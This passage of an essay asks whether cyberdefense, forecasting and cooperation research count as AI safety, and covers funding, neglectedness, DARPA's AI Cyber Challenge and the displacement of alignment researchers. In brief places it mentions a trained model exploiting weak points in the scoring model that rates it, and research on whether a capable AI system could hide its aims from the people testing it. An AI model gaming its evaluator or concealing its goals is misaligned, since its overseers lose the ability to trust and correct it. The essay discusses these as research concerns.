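| Treaty-drafting assistant | Cooperation | Almost all of it, unless it was built for treaties on AI |
| Bargaining rules for AI agents | Cooperation | Rules for today's agents; little of the case about catastrophe |

Each strand contains one project that depends heavily on AI progress and one that mostly doesn't. The first premise is therefore true of only some projects in each strand, so the argument can exclude particular projects but not a whole strand. The premise can even be true of a program in one use and false in another, since a detector that protects hospital records could protect model weights with little change to its design.

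The 2021 paper's one-line summary of systemic safety would also exclude some of this work. Hendrycks and colleagues described the area as using ML to address risks to "how ML systems are handled". Protecting model weights fits that description, but a malware detector for hospitals fits only if it protects the hospital's own AI systems.

### What the halt leaves out

A project can be AI safety research even if it would still be useful after AI development halted. Today's chatbots, for example, can produce instructions for making bombs, and filtering out such answers would be as useful after a halt as before. If a halt would make a project pointless, that is still good evidence that the project is linked to AI risk.

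The hospital detector shows a related problem with the first premise. Even if the dangers would exist without advanced AI, they could be much smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that hospitals would suffer 100 serious attacks a year if AI progress halted and 300 if it continued. The detector would still be worth building after a halt, but further AI progress would account for two-thirds of the attacks it had to stop.

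Defenders have given reasons to expect an increase, though not figures like these. Hendrycks's *Systemic Safety* suggests that easier attacks could draw more people into hacking. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* adds that states' restraint has limited attacks on critical infrastructure, and that AI may soon let groups without such restraint carry out large attacks. If they are right, even general cyberdefense is partly about a danger from AI. Establishing how large a part would take evidence other than the fact that hospitals had trouble with malware in 2017.

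### Adversarial robustness as a test case

Adversarial robustness is a useful check on the second premise because many researchers already treat it as safety work, although it also serves other purposes. The aim is to build models that still behave correctly when someone chooses inputs to fool them. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that all contemporary machine learning systems are vulnerable to such attacks and that this poses serious problems for existing alignment proposals.

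Woodside and Hendrycks explain that designers might train one model to score actions by how well they fit human values, then train a second model to earn high scores. If the scoring model has weak points, the second model may learn to exploit them without any human attacker, much as the boat-racing program exploited its game's scoring. Making the scoring model harder to fool would therefore help with misaligned goals.

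Research on adversarial robustness would help with much besides AI risk. Woodside and Hendrycks mention Tesla's efforts to make its cars' software more robust, and a bank would want a fraud detector that criminals can't easily fool. Much of the case for robustness would still hold if AI progress stopped. If research had to benefit only AI safety to count as AI safety work, adversarial robustness would not qualify.

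Requiring safety work to use methods specific to AI risk would also be too strict, as anomaly detection shows. This technique, which flags inputs unlike those a model was trained on, appears in two parts of Woodside and Hendrycks's agenda. They classify it under monitoring, where one use would be to catch AI systems that had begun to cause harm, and they report that researchers also use it in cyberdefense to find malicious code.

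These examples do not answer the objection to the hospital detector. A critic can consistently accept adversarial robustness research and reject the detector if "specific" refers to the source of the danger. When a stranger's sticker fools a self-driving car, the fault is in the AI system, so robustness research is specific in this sense even though drivers benefit. An attack by an ordinary criminal who locks a hospital's files may involve no AI at all.

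Other critics might prefer to give up robustness too. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch scored research areas by how helpful they are to existential safety. He gave 1 out of 10 to a related kind of robustness, which concerns inputs unlike the training data, whether or not anyone chose them to cause trouble. He gave 2 to multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn by trial and error in a shared setting, but only 1 to preference learning, which infers what people want from their choices and is a common approach to alignment. The scores were, in his words, "entirely subjective", and they measure how helpful an area is, not whether it counts as AI safety. Still, they suggest that critics who hope a stricter standard would remove only the systemic strands may be wrong.

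### The rejoinder about budgets

The critic can concede all this and make the more modest claim that money set aside for AI risk should go to projects according to how much they reduce that risk. On this view, safer hospitals and better-informed leaders are real benefits, but health services should pay for hospital security and foreign ministries should pay for geopolitical forecasts.

The reasoning is sound for a donor whose money really is set aside for reducing AI risk. Suppose a hospital detector costs £1 million and would prevent £5 million of ordinary damage, but the donor values its effect on AI risk at only £300,000. If another £1 million project would reduce AI risk by an amount the donor values at £2 million, the donor should choose that project, even though the detector may do more good overall. A donor who cares about every kind of benefit and has made no such commitment would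 also have to count the £5 million.

However, this is an argument about priority, and it also applies to work that critics accept as AI safety. For example, carmakers have their own reasons to pay for robust vision systems, as AI companies do to protect their model weights.

The safety donor may still have reason to pay part of the cost. If the health service put up £900,000 and the detector would not be built without the donor's £100,000, the donor would get £300,000 worth of risk reduction, which is three times the outlay, compared with twice the outlay for the rival project. If the health service would have paid the full million anyway, the donor's £100,000 would have achieved almost nothing.

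## The objection that industry and governments already pay for this work

A safety donor who helps pay for a malware detector achieves almost nothing if a health service would have bought it anyway. Critics extend this reasoning to whole fields, arguing that a donor worried about AI risk should spend the next dollar elsewhere because companies and governments already spend heavily on computer security, and others pay for forecasting and cooperation research.

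This objection concerns how much priority the work should get, not whether it counts as AI safety. It depends on the claim that industry and governments already fund the work well, which can be partly checked against spending figures, and on the idea that an extra dollar does less good in a well-funded field.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

That idea comes from a framework that donors in the effective altruism movement use to compare problems. Importance is how much good it would do to solve a problem, and tractability is how much progress extra effort would bring. A common version multiplies these two by neglectedness, with each factor written as a ratio:

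good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The units in the middle cancel, leaving good done per dollar. Existing funding affects the last ratio. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase for a field with $10 million a year, but only 0.001% for a field with $100 billion.

Heavy funding usually lowers the value of the next dollar because donors and companies tend to pay for the most promising projects first. In a simple model, every doubling of resources brings the same amount of progress. Progress is k log R, where R is the field's resources and k is a constant, and an extra dollar adds k/R. A field with ten times the money would have to be ten times as important or tractable for the next dollar to do as much good there.

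The assumption that additional funding achieves less than earlier funding can fail in a very small field. Such a field may lack the shared datasets and experienced supervisors that make a new researcher productive, so its second million dollars could achieve more than its first. Computer security is too large a field for this exception to apply.

### The puzzle of the 2022 ratings

Woodside and Hendrycks's 2022 post gave cyberdefense, forecasting and cooperation research the highest rating for neglectedness. They explained that few researchers worked on cooperation, and wrote that "few care about superforecasting, let alone ML for forecasting" (superforecasting is unusually accurate forecasting by people). Their only reason for the cyberdefense rating was that security researchers were short of computing power.

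The cyberdefense rating is hard to square with the size of the security industry. The reason given for it, a shortage of computing power, suggests that a donor could buy something useful, but it doesn't show that the field as a whole is underfunded. The rating probably covered something narrower, published machine learning research on defense. Hendrycks and his co-authors had complained in their 2021 agenda that there was very little research on using deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind most modern AI, for cybersecurity.

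Hendrycks and Woodside were stricter with interpretability, which is research on how a model arrives at its outputs. They gave it one dot for neglectedness because many organisations funded it and it had a large community. Among the criticisms of the area, they listed several tens of millions of dollars in funding from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. A year later, DARPA began a competition in AI for cyberdefense with prizes on the same scale. By the standard they applied to interpretability, at least part of cyberdefense research would no longer deserve three dots.

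### How much money each strand receives

The market research company Gartner (2025) projected that customers worldwide would spend $213 billion on information security in 2025. Gartner has since raised that figure to $217.7 billion and expects $247.5 billion in 2026, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner’s $247.5B security forecast makes post-quantum firewall refreshes the only upgrade* (2026). Other forecasters define the market differently, and Cybercrime Magazine's *Global Cybersecurity Market Forecasts From Cybersecurity Ventures, Forrester, Gartner* (2026) gives totals for 2026 that range from Forrester's $200 billion to Cybersecurity Ventures' $522 billion.

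Little of this money funds what a grantmaker would call research. It pays for firewalls, software subscriptions and outside experts, and services alone account for $93.5 billion of the 2026 total. The part closest to cyberdefense research is what Gartner calls AI-amplified security, which means existing security products with AI built in. Gartner expects customers to spend $49 billion on these products in 2026. According to Software Strategies Blog, that sum is part of the security budget, not an addition to it. Some of it presumably also pays for the non-AI parts of these products.

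Customers spend far less on protecting AI systems themselves. Gartner (2026) expects them to spend $2.8 billion on it in 2026, about 1% of all security spending.

The largest sums in forecasting have gone to prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a rough probability. In October 2025 Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, announced an investment of up to $2 billion in the prediction market company Polymarket. Governments and philanthropists have also funded forecasting. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament to find better ways of combining people's forecasts.

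Most of that money has not gone to forecasting research. A prediction market needs traders and contracts that people want to trade, but a head of government needs a model that is well calibrated on questions that may not interest any trader. Researchers can still compare a model's forecasts with market prices.

Cooperation research has much smaller sponsors. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds the field, began in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from the organisation now called Macroscopic Ventures. Macroscopic still lists cooperation between advanced AI systems among its AI safety priorities, along with misuse and the welfare of AI systems. It plans to give about $100 million in 2026, only part of which will go to cooperation.

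For comparison, the main philanthropic funders of AI safety as a whole gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and could give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million of the 2025 total and is expected to give $1 billion of the 2026 total. These totals are rough, partly because Coefficient Giving's 2025 amount leaves out grants it did not publish. The 2026 amount for Longview Philanthropy, another large funder, depends on its giving as much in the second half of the year as in the first. Some dollars are counted twice because some funders give through one another. The totals also leave out spending by AI companies and most governments.

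| Money | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Information security worldwide | 2026 forecast | $247.5 billion |
| Security products with AI built in (part of the total above) | 2026 forecast | $49 billion |
| Protection of AI systems | 2026 forecast | $2.8 billion |
| Intercontinental Exchange's investment in Polymarket | Announced in 2025 | Up to $2 billion |
| First commitment to the Cooperative AI Foundation | 2021 | $15 million |
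| Philanthropy for AI safety | 2026 estimate | About $1.8 billion |

Security spending is thus almost 140 times as large as AI safety philanthropy. The two overlap a little, because the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could provide about $250 million of the 2026 philanthropy through a programme that includes cybersecurity. These figures support the objection for cyberdefense, but they offer little support for it in the case of cooperation research.

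### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Market totals don't show whether anyone has paid for the research that the 2021 agenda proposed. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge is a better test, because one of the agenda's main proposals was machine learning that finds and repairs insecure code. DARPA ran the competition from 2023 to 2025 with its counterpart for health research. Teams had to build systems that would find and fix flaws in open-source software, on which much critical infrastructure depends. The rules prohibited human interaction (Trail of Bits, 2025).

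Forty-two teams entered. DARPA (2024) reports that in the August 2024 semifinal, the teams' systems found 22 flaws planted by the organisers and patched 15 of them. The systems also found one genuine flaw, in the database program SQLite3. Seven teams went on to the final a year later.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed the final from the teams' code, the competition's records and discussions with organisers and finalists. The scored part used 24 real programs, including the network analyser Wireshark, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. Most were new flaws modelled on old ones, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data. Each task covered either a whole program or only a recent change to it. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credits, and its system ran unaided for about 143 hours.

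The scoring favoured repairs, with up to six points for a patch that removed a flaw without breaking the program and up to two for an input that triggered the flaw. A team could also earn one point for judging whether another tool's warning was genuine. It could gain or lose up to seven for grouping findings about the same flaw, because wrong groupings waste developers' time. Late submissions earned as little as half the points, and frequent errors reduced a team's score.

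DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal, teams had found 37%. Some of the improvement may be due to changes in the rules and the smaller, stronger set of teams. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 such flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 patches were for Java programs and none were for C programs.

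The teams spent about $359,000 on computing and language models in the final, or roughly $152 for each successful task. DARPA compared this with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay people who report flaws. That comparison understates the systems' cost, since the $152 excludes two years of development and the prizes. Team Atlanta received $4 million for winning, Trail of Bits received $3 million and Theori received $1.5 million. Prizes over the whole competition totaled $29.5 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in language model credits for the final.

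The results also depended less on new AI research than readers might infer from the headline figures. Zhang and colleagues ran fuzzing, a standard technique that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones make it crash. Under laboratory conditions, it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Two fairly simple AI agents, given an input that triggered each flaw, correctly patched 31 and 33 flaws. The researchers concluded that a system applying such techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Two leading systems stopped scoring partway through, probably in part because Wireshark filled their disks.

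Language models helped six of the seven systems each find 7 to 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed, often by reading a recent change to the code and working out what input would exploit it.

The objection looks right for software repair. Within four years of the agenda's publication, a government had paid for research on finding and patching flaws, AI companies had contributed, and the finalists had agreed to open-source their systems. The competition did not test the agenda's proposals for detecting intruders and malicious programs, but businesses already buy tools for this. Gartner expects businesses to spend $21.3 billion in 2026 on products that protect individual computers and similar devices, according to Software Strategies Blog.

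A donor could still find work that DARPA did not pay for. Woodside and Hendrycks wanted methods that attackers could not easily use, but the competition gave points for inputs that trigger flaws, which attackers also want. Another possible gap is getting software maintainers to adopt the tools. DARPA and its partner added $1.4 million for teams to build their systems into software relevant to critical infrastructure, a small sum compared with the prize fund. Some of that work has continued. OpenSSF's *AIxCC Part 4* (2026), a podcast episode from an open-source security foundation, describes teams finding real bugs in the Linux kernel and the printing system CUPS after the competition, and a project to combine the best parts of their tools.

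### How a rich field can contain a poor one

Defenders can reply that total spending figures don't show gaps like these. An invented example shows how much a gap could matter. Suppose the world spends $200 billion a year on computer security, and solving the whole problem would be worth $1 trillion. One small part of the problem, helping volunteers repair free software that AI laboratories use, receives $10 million a year and would be worth $1 billion to solve. Assume that in either case a 1% increase in resources solves 0.1% of the problem.

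| Effect of an extra $1 million | Spread across the whole field | Spent on the small part |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in resources | 0.0005% | 10% |
| Share of the problem solved | 0.00005% | 1% |
| Value | $500,000 | $10 million |

The small part contains a thousandth of the field's value but receives only one twenty-thousandth of its money, so the donation does twenty times as much good there as it would in the field as a whole. A donor who looked only at the field's $200 billion in funding would miss this opportunity.

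However, the example assumes that none of the other spending helps the volunteers. Suppose 0.1% of the $200 billion does, perhaps because security companies report flaws in the same free software. The small part is then supported by $210 million instead of $10 million. An extra $1 million is an increase of about 0.48%, worth roughly $480,000, which is slightly less than the same money would achieve across the whole field. Anyone answering the objection therefore has to show both that a gap exists and that the other spending does not help fill it.

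Protecting AI systems receives 1% of security spending, which looks like a real gap. But Gartner expects that spending to grow by 83% in 2026 and 69% in 2027, and reports a wave of startups entering parts of the market. Customers are quickly funding the protection that ordinary businesses need, such as controls on how employees use AI. This growth doesn't show that they are also paying to keep a hostile government from stealing a laboratory's most capable model.

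### Discounting work done for other purposes

Funders need some way to count spending that helps with a problem only by accident. Ignoring it makes the problem look too neglected, and counting all of it makes the problem look too well funded. The usual compromise is to apply a discount:

effective resources = money spent on the problem itself + (1 − discount) × money spent on related work for other reasons

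With an 80% discount, for example, $100 million of related work counts as $20 million.

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used this method to examine whether alignment was as neglected as people believed. The author estimated how many academics worked on AI and what share of their work might help to control advanced systems. Even after treating this work as 80% less effective than research aimed directly at the problem, the post concluded that academics might contribute about as much as all effective altruist work on AI safety. The author described the estimates as very uncertain.

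Several commenters thought the discount should be larger. One argued that alignment probably needs people who are trying to solve it, because research with another purpose tends to miss the core difficulties. Another pointed out that almost any cause has a big related academic field, and that it would be strange to say animal welfare isn't neglected just because many scientists study animals.

Defenders of the systemic strands can use the same argument, but the discount for cyberdefense would have to be enormous to answer the objection. If 99% of the expected security spending in 2026 is irrelevant to AI risk, the remaining 1% is still about $2.5 billion, more than philanthropists are likely to spend on all of AI safety that year. At 99.9%, it is about $250 million. Nobody has measured the true figure, and a single figure for the whole field would be misleading. The discount should be small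 for a patch to Linux, which protects an AI laboratory's servers as well as a bank's, whatever the programmer intended, and very large for a course that teaches office workers to spot fraudulent invoices.

### Buyers pay to protect themselves

Another reply is that companies buy security to prevent their own losses and have little reason to pay to prevent everyone else's. Suppose the theft of a model would cost an AI company $2 billion and the rest of the world $50 billion, and that better protection would cut the chance of theft from 2% to 1% a year. The protection is worth $20 million a year to the company and $500 million a year to everyone else. If it costs $100 million a year, the company will not buy it unless a regulator requires it or someone else contributes at least $80 million a year.

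Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Such costs give a safety donor a good reason to pay for protection beyond what a company wants for itself. They are a much weaker reason to fund ordinary malware detectors. If a hospital's own losses are enough to make it buy a detector, that detector will stop the same attacks as one funded by a donor worried about catastrophe.

Security spending also doesn't depend on self-interest alone. Gartner lists higher defense budgets and regulatory pressure among the reasons it expects spending to stay strong. Firewalls were the only product category whose growth it revised upwards in its September 2026 forecast. According to Software Strategies Blog, this is because many existing models cannot run the new encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, so requirements to adopt it will force early replacement, first among government,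 financial and defense organisations. The AI Cyber Challenge is an even clearer case, since DARPA paid for tools that anyone may use. Governments can correct the market's failure to protect outsiders, and already do so for some kinds of cyberdefense.

The reply works better for forecasting and cooperation research. Prediction markets earn money when people trade, so their owners have little reason to improve forecasts of an obscure border dispute. A company that builds bargaining agents wants them to win good terms for its customers. It has less reason to make them avoid threats that could start a wider conflict, because much of the benefit would go to people who will never pay the company.

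### Companies also pay for alignment

The last reply is that the objection would also apply to a great deal of alignment research, because companies fund that too. Customers want chatbots that follow instructions, so AI companies have commercial reasons to test their models, look for ways to make them misbehave, and monitor them in use. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment. At an illustrative $500,000 per person, they would cost their employers more than $250 million a year, many times the Cooperative AI Foundation's founding commitment.

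This does not by itself answer the objection to cyberdefense, forecasting and cooperation research. A critic can consistently agree that donors should leave product safety to the companies that profit from it, and reserve their money for alignment research that no product needs yet. One example is research on whether a system far more capable than today's could hide its aims from the people testing it. Companies have less reason to pay for such research before the problem affects sales, although some already do.

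But a critic who takes this position can no longer use commercial funding to rank alignment as a whole above systemic safety. Philanthropic money for AI safety has also grown quickly. Coefficient Giving spent about $46 million on it in 2023, and its published grants in 2025 came to about $400 million, though the two figures may not cover quite the same work. Alignment research is probably less neglected than when Woodside and Hendrycks made their ratings. A donor who considered only neglectedness would have to choose a cooperation project on how AI agents can make credible promises over a project to make chatbots follow instructions more reliably.

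## The objection that it displaces work on misaligned goals

A systemic safety project can do some good and still leave the world worse off if its people and money would have done more good elsewhere. Critics who worry most about misaligned goals fear this loss, called displacement. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, wrote that people who think the real problem with AI is something more immediate are tempted to "syphon funding/talent away" from alignment research, among other things. The comment was about problems such as racist models and broken markets, but the same worry applies to cyberdefense, forecasting and cooperation research.

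### Four things to lose

Systemic safety work could take money, researchers, or policymakers' attention away from work on misaligned goals, or it could change what the label "AI safety" means. Each of these effects happens only under certain conditions.

A grant for a malware detector takes money from alignment research only if the funder would otherwise have spent it there. DARPA's prizes for the AI Cyber Challenge, for example, almost certainly took no money from alignment research. But a foundation with a fixed annual budget for AI safety does have to choose, because money it gives to one project can't go to another.

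The conditions are stricter for researchers. Someone who joins a cyberdefense team displaces alignment research only if they were able and willing to do it, had a real chance of getting a job in it, and would have been hard to replace in that job with someone equally good.

Policymakers have limited time for AI, but time spent on AI-assisted hacking doesn't necessarily reduce the time they spend on misaligned goals. A minister alarmed by the hacking might ask for a briefing on everything else that could go wrong with AI.

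The "AI safety" label stops being useful if people rely on it but can't learn from it what they want to know. A donor who wants to prevent catastrophe from misaligned goals might give to an "AI safety" fund without checking what it supports. A vague label could then divert money, as well as research effort, from work on misaligned goals.

### A break-even model

A simple model shows when displacing researchers does more harm than good. Suppose a systemic safety programme employs N people. A share f of them would otherwise have done alignment research, and the rest would have done work with no effect on AI risk. If an alignment researcher's work is worth 1 and a systemic researcher's is worth r, the programme gains Nr and costs Nf:

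net effect = N(r − f)

The programme causes a net loss when f is greater than r. The table uses invented numbers for two programmes of 100 people, with r set at 0.3 in both.

| | Most recruits come from outside the field | Most recruits come from within it |
|---|---|---|
| Would otherwise have done alignment research | 10 people | 70 people |
| Value of the systemic work | 30 | 30 |
| Value of the alignment research lost | 10 | 70 |
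| Net effect | +20 | −40 |

People can agree about f, the share of a programme's researchers drawn from alignment, and still disagree about the programme, because r, the value of its work relative to alignment research, depends on what they think causes catastrophes. Someone who believes that only alignment research can prevent a catastrophe will set r close to zero and count even one diverted researcher as a loss. Someone who thinks a stolen model is as dangerous as a misaligned one will set r close to 1, and then even a programme staffed entirely by former alignment researchers roughly breaks even. The displacement objection therefore depends on a judgment about how much the systemic work is worth, as well as on how many researchers it diverts.

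The model also leaves out the programme's budget. Suppose the same money could have brought 25 more people into alignment research. The programme that recruits from outside then has a net effect of 30 − 10 − 25, or −5. Recruiting outsiders is not enough to avoid displacement if their salaries come from money that would otherwise have hired alignment researchers.

The calculation also omits two effects that favour the programme. First, when people leave alignment research, others may take their places. If the replacements do 80% as well, and would otherwise have done nothing for AI safety, the programme that recruits from within reduces alignment research by only 14 units instead of 70, for a net effect of +16. Second, some outsiders may later move on to alignment. Each one who does adds a further 0.7 units, the difference in value between the two kinds of work.

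Finally, the model weights all alignment researchers equally. Losing someone who supervises four others could harm alignment research far more than losing a recent graduate.

### Recruitment against displacement

Hendrycks argued that a broad agenda would attract mainstream machine learning researchers, which amounts to claiming that f is low. He also had a reason to think the number of researchers matters. In his comments for the Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that safe systems require many incremental improvements, made quickly, and that a handful of researchers devoted to existential risk could not produce them. He accused the alignment community of "textbook territorialism" and warned that the field would not grow if its members sneered at work useful for both near-term and long-term safety.

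In *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay from December 2024, alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a reason to doubt that growth helps. He imagines two newcomers. Alice picks a hard problem, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for other work. Bob picks an easier problem and soon has results, so he stays and funders keep paying him. Funders can see that Bob is making progress on something, but it is very hard to measure whether his work makes humanity safer. If this happens repeatedly across a field, most people end up working on easy problems.

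The systemic strands look vulnerable to this process, since a team can count the flaws it patched or score its forecasts against events. But Wentworth was writing about alignment research itself, and he thinks most of it already has this fault. If he is right, the typical researcher who leaves for a cyberdefense programme was not working on the hard problems either, and the loss is much smaller than assumed in the model. His argument therefore supports protecting the few researchers who do work on those problems more than it supports protecting the field's headcount.

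Wentworth's argument also relies on invented characters, and he says he is mostly taking it as given that researchers have settled for easy problems. One LessWrong reviewer replied that much of what he criticises is a sensible preference for solvable problems, and that he was wrong about checkable facts such as the technical background of trainees. Another reviewer found his account insightful.

Some evidence suggests that money and students can change what researchers study. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra describes safety as a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. In a 2024 paper that the article cites, she and Sarah Wiegreffe described how the demand for advisors had pushed some academics who study language processing towards mechanistic interpretability. Those academics came from outside the safety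 community, as Hendrycks hoped recruits would. But students and grants could draw researchers away from work on misaligned goals in the same way.

### What the numbers can and can't settle

A survey asking people in the three strands what they would otherwise be doing would decide the matter, but nobody appears to have published one. There also appears to be no public yearly record of how many researchers, fellowships and grants have gone to each strand and how many to alignment. The value of f is therefore unknown for all three.

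The available figures don't measure displacement. In May 2026 Marcus Abramovitch, commenting on a forum post by lukeprog (2026), *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, extrapolated from older counts to about 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that this was probably too low, because the older counts missed staff at AI companies and academics doing relevant work. Even a perfect total would not show who had moved from one kind of research to another. Arb Research's review of technical AI safety can't show this either, because it leaves out security.

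Data on fellowships, which train people to enter the field, are a little more informative. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published work on hiring in the field, between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows should finish technical research programmes in 2026. MATS, a well-known programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety. That figure doesn't separate alignment from other safety work, and less prestigious programmes may place a smaller share of their fellows, according to the review.

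The same review found very few programmes that train people for AI security, although nearly half of the AI company vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board asked for information security skills. This suggests security is not yet drawing a large share of the field's trainees. But it is weak evidence about cyberdefense research, because many of those jobs presumably involve protecting the companies' own models and computers.

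The AI Cyber Challenge also suggests that f may well be low for cyberdefense. The prizewinners Trail of Bits and Theori are security companies whose staff would probably have kept looking for software flaws without the competition. The value of f is probably higher for research on cooperation between AI agents, which requires much the same skills as alignment research and appeals to many of the same people.

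### Whether money or talent was scarcer

How much displacement matters also depends on what the field is short of. In 2025 and 2026, most of the evidence suggested that it was short of experienced people.

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described many talented newcomers but too few senior researchers to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality drops, even with money to hire more, so organisations looked for people who needed little supervision. Juniors also faced fierce competition for fellowships. Transformer reported that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years, and many fellowships accepted fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

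Funders were short of people too. lukeprog, who works at Coefficient Giving, wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but that very few people could find and vet projects for them. He expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and said that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

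His post was a job advertisement, and some readers doubted it. The writer Scott Alexander named five organisations he thought could make good use of another $10 million. lukeprog replied that a good organisation might still fall below his funder's standard for returns, or be waiting for someone to review it. Abramovitch assumed there were about 50 full-time grantmakers, or one for every 28 people in the field, and he thought a grantmaker could handle more. He added that if money was plentiful, perhaps some grantmakers should do the research themselves.

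So some organisations were still short of money, but the field as a whole seems to have lacked experienced people more than money. This weakens the objection about money. If $1 million would otherwise have sat in an account for a year, giving it to a cooperation project takes little from alignment research in that year. But the grantmaker's time is scarce. Spending a week on a forecasting proposal delays the review of an alignment proposal, and unfamiliar subjects probably take longer to judge.

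The objection that this work draws researchers away from alignment is weaker for junior researchers than for senior ones. When a junior researcher leaves alignment for cyberdefense, hundreds of people may apply for the place, and the best of them may be nearly as good. A senior researcher is hard to replace, and the juniors who depended on her may not find another supervisor. A critic should therefore worry less about how many people a systemic programme employs than about who leads it. A programme led by an established security engineer or game theorist would take little of the senior talent that alignment research lacks.

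The people MATS Research interviewed expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI systems took over more of it, and judgment about which research to pursue to become more valuable. If they are right, the supply of junior researchers will matter even less, and diverting a senior researcher from work on misaligned goals will be a greater loss.

### Attention from policymakers

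The best experiments on whether one worry about AI displaces another tested the general public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, emphasised its immediate effects on society, or described its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms.

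This counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern to divide among the dangers of AI. But critics of systemic safety fear displacement in the other direction, with a familiar problem such as hacking drawing concern away from the less familiar one of misaligned goals. As a reader of *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* pointed out, the experiments don't show that concern about nearer problems leaves concern about catastrophe intact. Reading a headline also takes a participant almost no time, while a legislator who holds a hearing on one subject has less time for another.

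The evidence on whether policymakers have been distracted consists mostly of impressions. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, once believed that talk of existential risk was a distraction. He now thinks it has diverted neither people's opinions nor the coalitions that lobby governments. He says that since President Biden's executive order on AI in 2023, campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts despite being unwilling to work together.

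Cyberattacks may even help draw attention to other dangers. To persuade people to work on AI safety grants, lukeprog began with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system.

### Diluting the label

People had already broadened the term "AI safety" before anyone proposed systemic safety. In *Alignment and safety part one*, a founding research director of what is now Britain's AI Security Institute recalls that people worried about extinction adopted the term around 2015. In his view, they were trying to make their concern respectable by including ordinary problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. He cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the list that Hendrycks and his co-authors later expanded.

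As a result of the change, the institute's other research director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher. According to the essay, people had popularised "AI existential safety" to counter the dilution of "AI safety".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first to write about extinction risk from AI, said in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that people who work on AI bias had mostly been scornful of extinction risk. He guessed that they were broadening any word used for efforts against extinction "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". That explanation doesn't fit cyberdefense and cooperation research well, because Hendrycks and Woodside put them forward out of worry about existential risk.

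*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), an analysis of peer-reviewed papers, also defends a wide label. It found that researchers address a wide range of risks under the name, and it argues that acknowledging this would bring more people into the discussion. Its sample probably understates work on misaligned goals, because many of the researchers who do that work publish on preprint servers or on LessWrong, as Transformer describes, and some never submit to a journal or conference. Surveying peer-reviewed papers is a good way to learn how academics use the term, but it isn't enough to decide how donors should use it.

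Some researchers and organisations still use "AI safety" only for catastrophic risks from future systems, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini complain about. A student or donor may therefore find the term used with quite different meanings.

The harm from this seems real but fairly easy to limit. A donor who cares about misaligned goals can specify that problem when setting up a fund, and a grantmaker can publish how much went to alignment and how much to cyberdefense. These records would also provide some of the missing evidence on displacement. People who know little about the field have less protection, because they are the most likely to take the label "AI safety" at face value.

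### Working under other names

Some people in AI safety now wonder whether there should be a single field. Security researchers could study AI-assisted attacks as computer security, and economists could study bargaining between AI agents as economics, each by the standards of their own discipline. Nobody would have to stretch the term "AI safety" to cover this work. Most of these researchers would have been in those disciplines anyway, so few would be leaving alignment research.

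Another attraction of the proposal is independence. Many AI safety researchers work for the companies that build the most advanced models, and those companies have commercial reasons to prefer some conclusions about how hard the problem is. They would find it harder to influence several established disciplines at once. Transformer describes related problems in the present community, where funders and researchers often share offices and friends, a few ideas dominate, and newcomers sometimes rediscover methods academics already had.

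Researchers in established disciplines may judge work by its value against present threats and have little patience for questions about systems that don't exist yet. Publishing can also be slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a delay he compares to three years in other fields.

Separation might also suit some critics. Wentworth wants to recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist to work on the hardest alignment problems, and he thinks they should form a community mostly separate from the current field. If alignment researchers did this, they would care less about what else people called AI safety.

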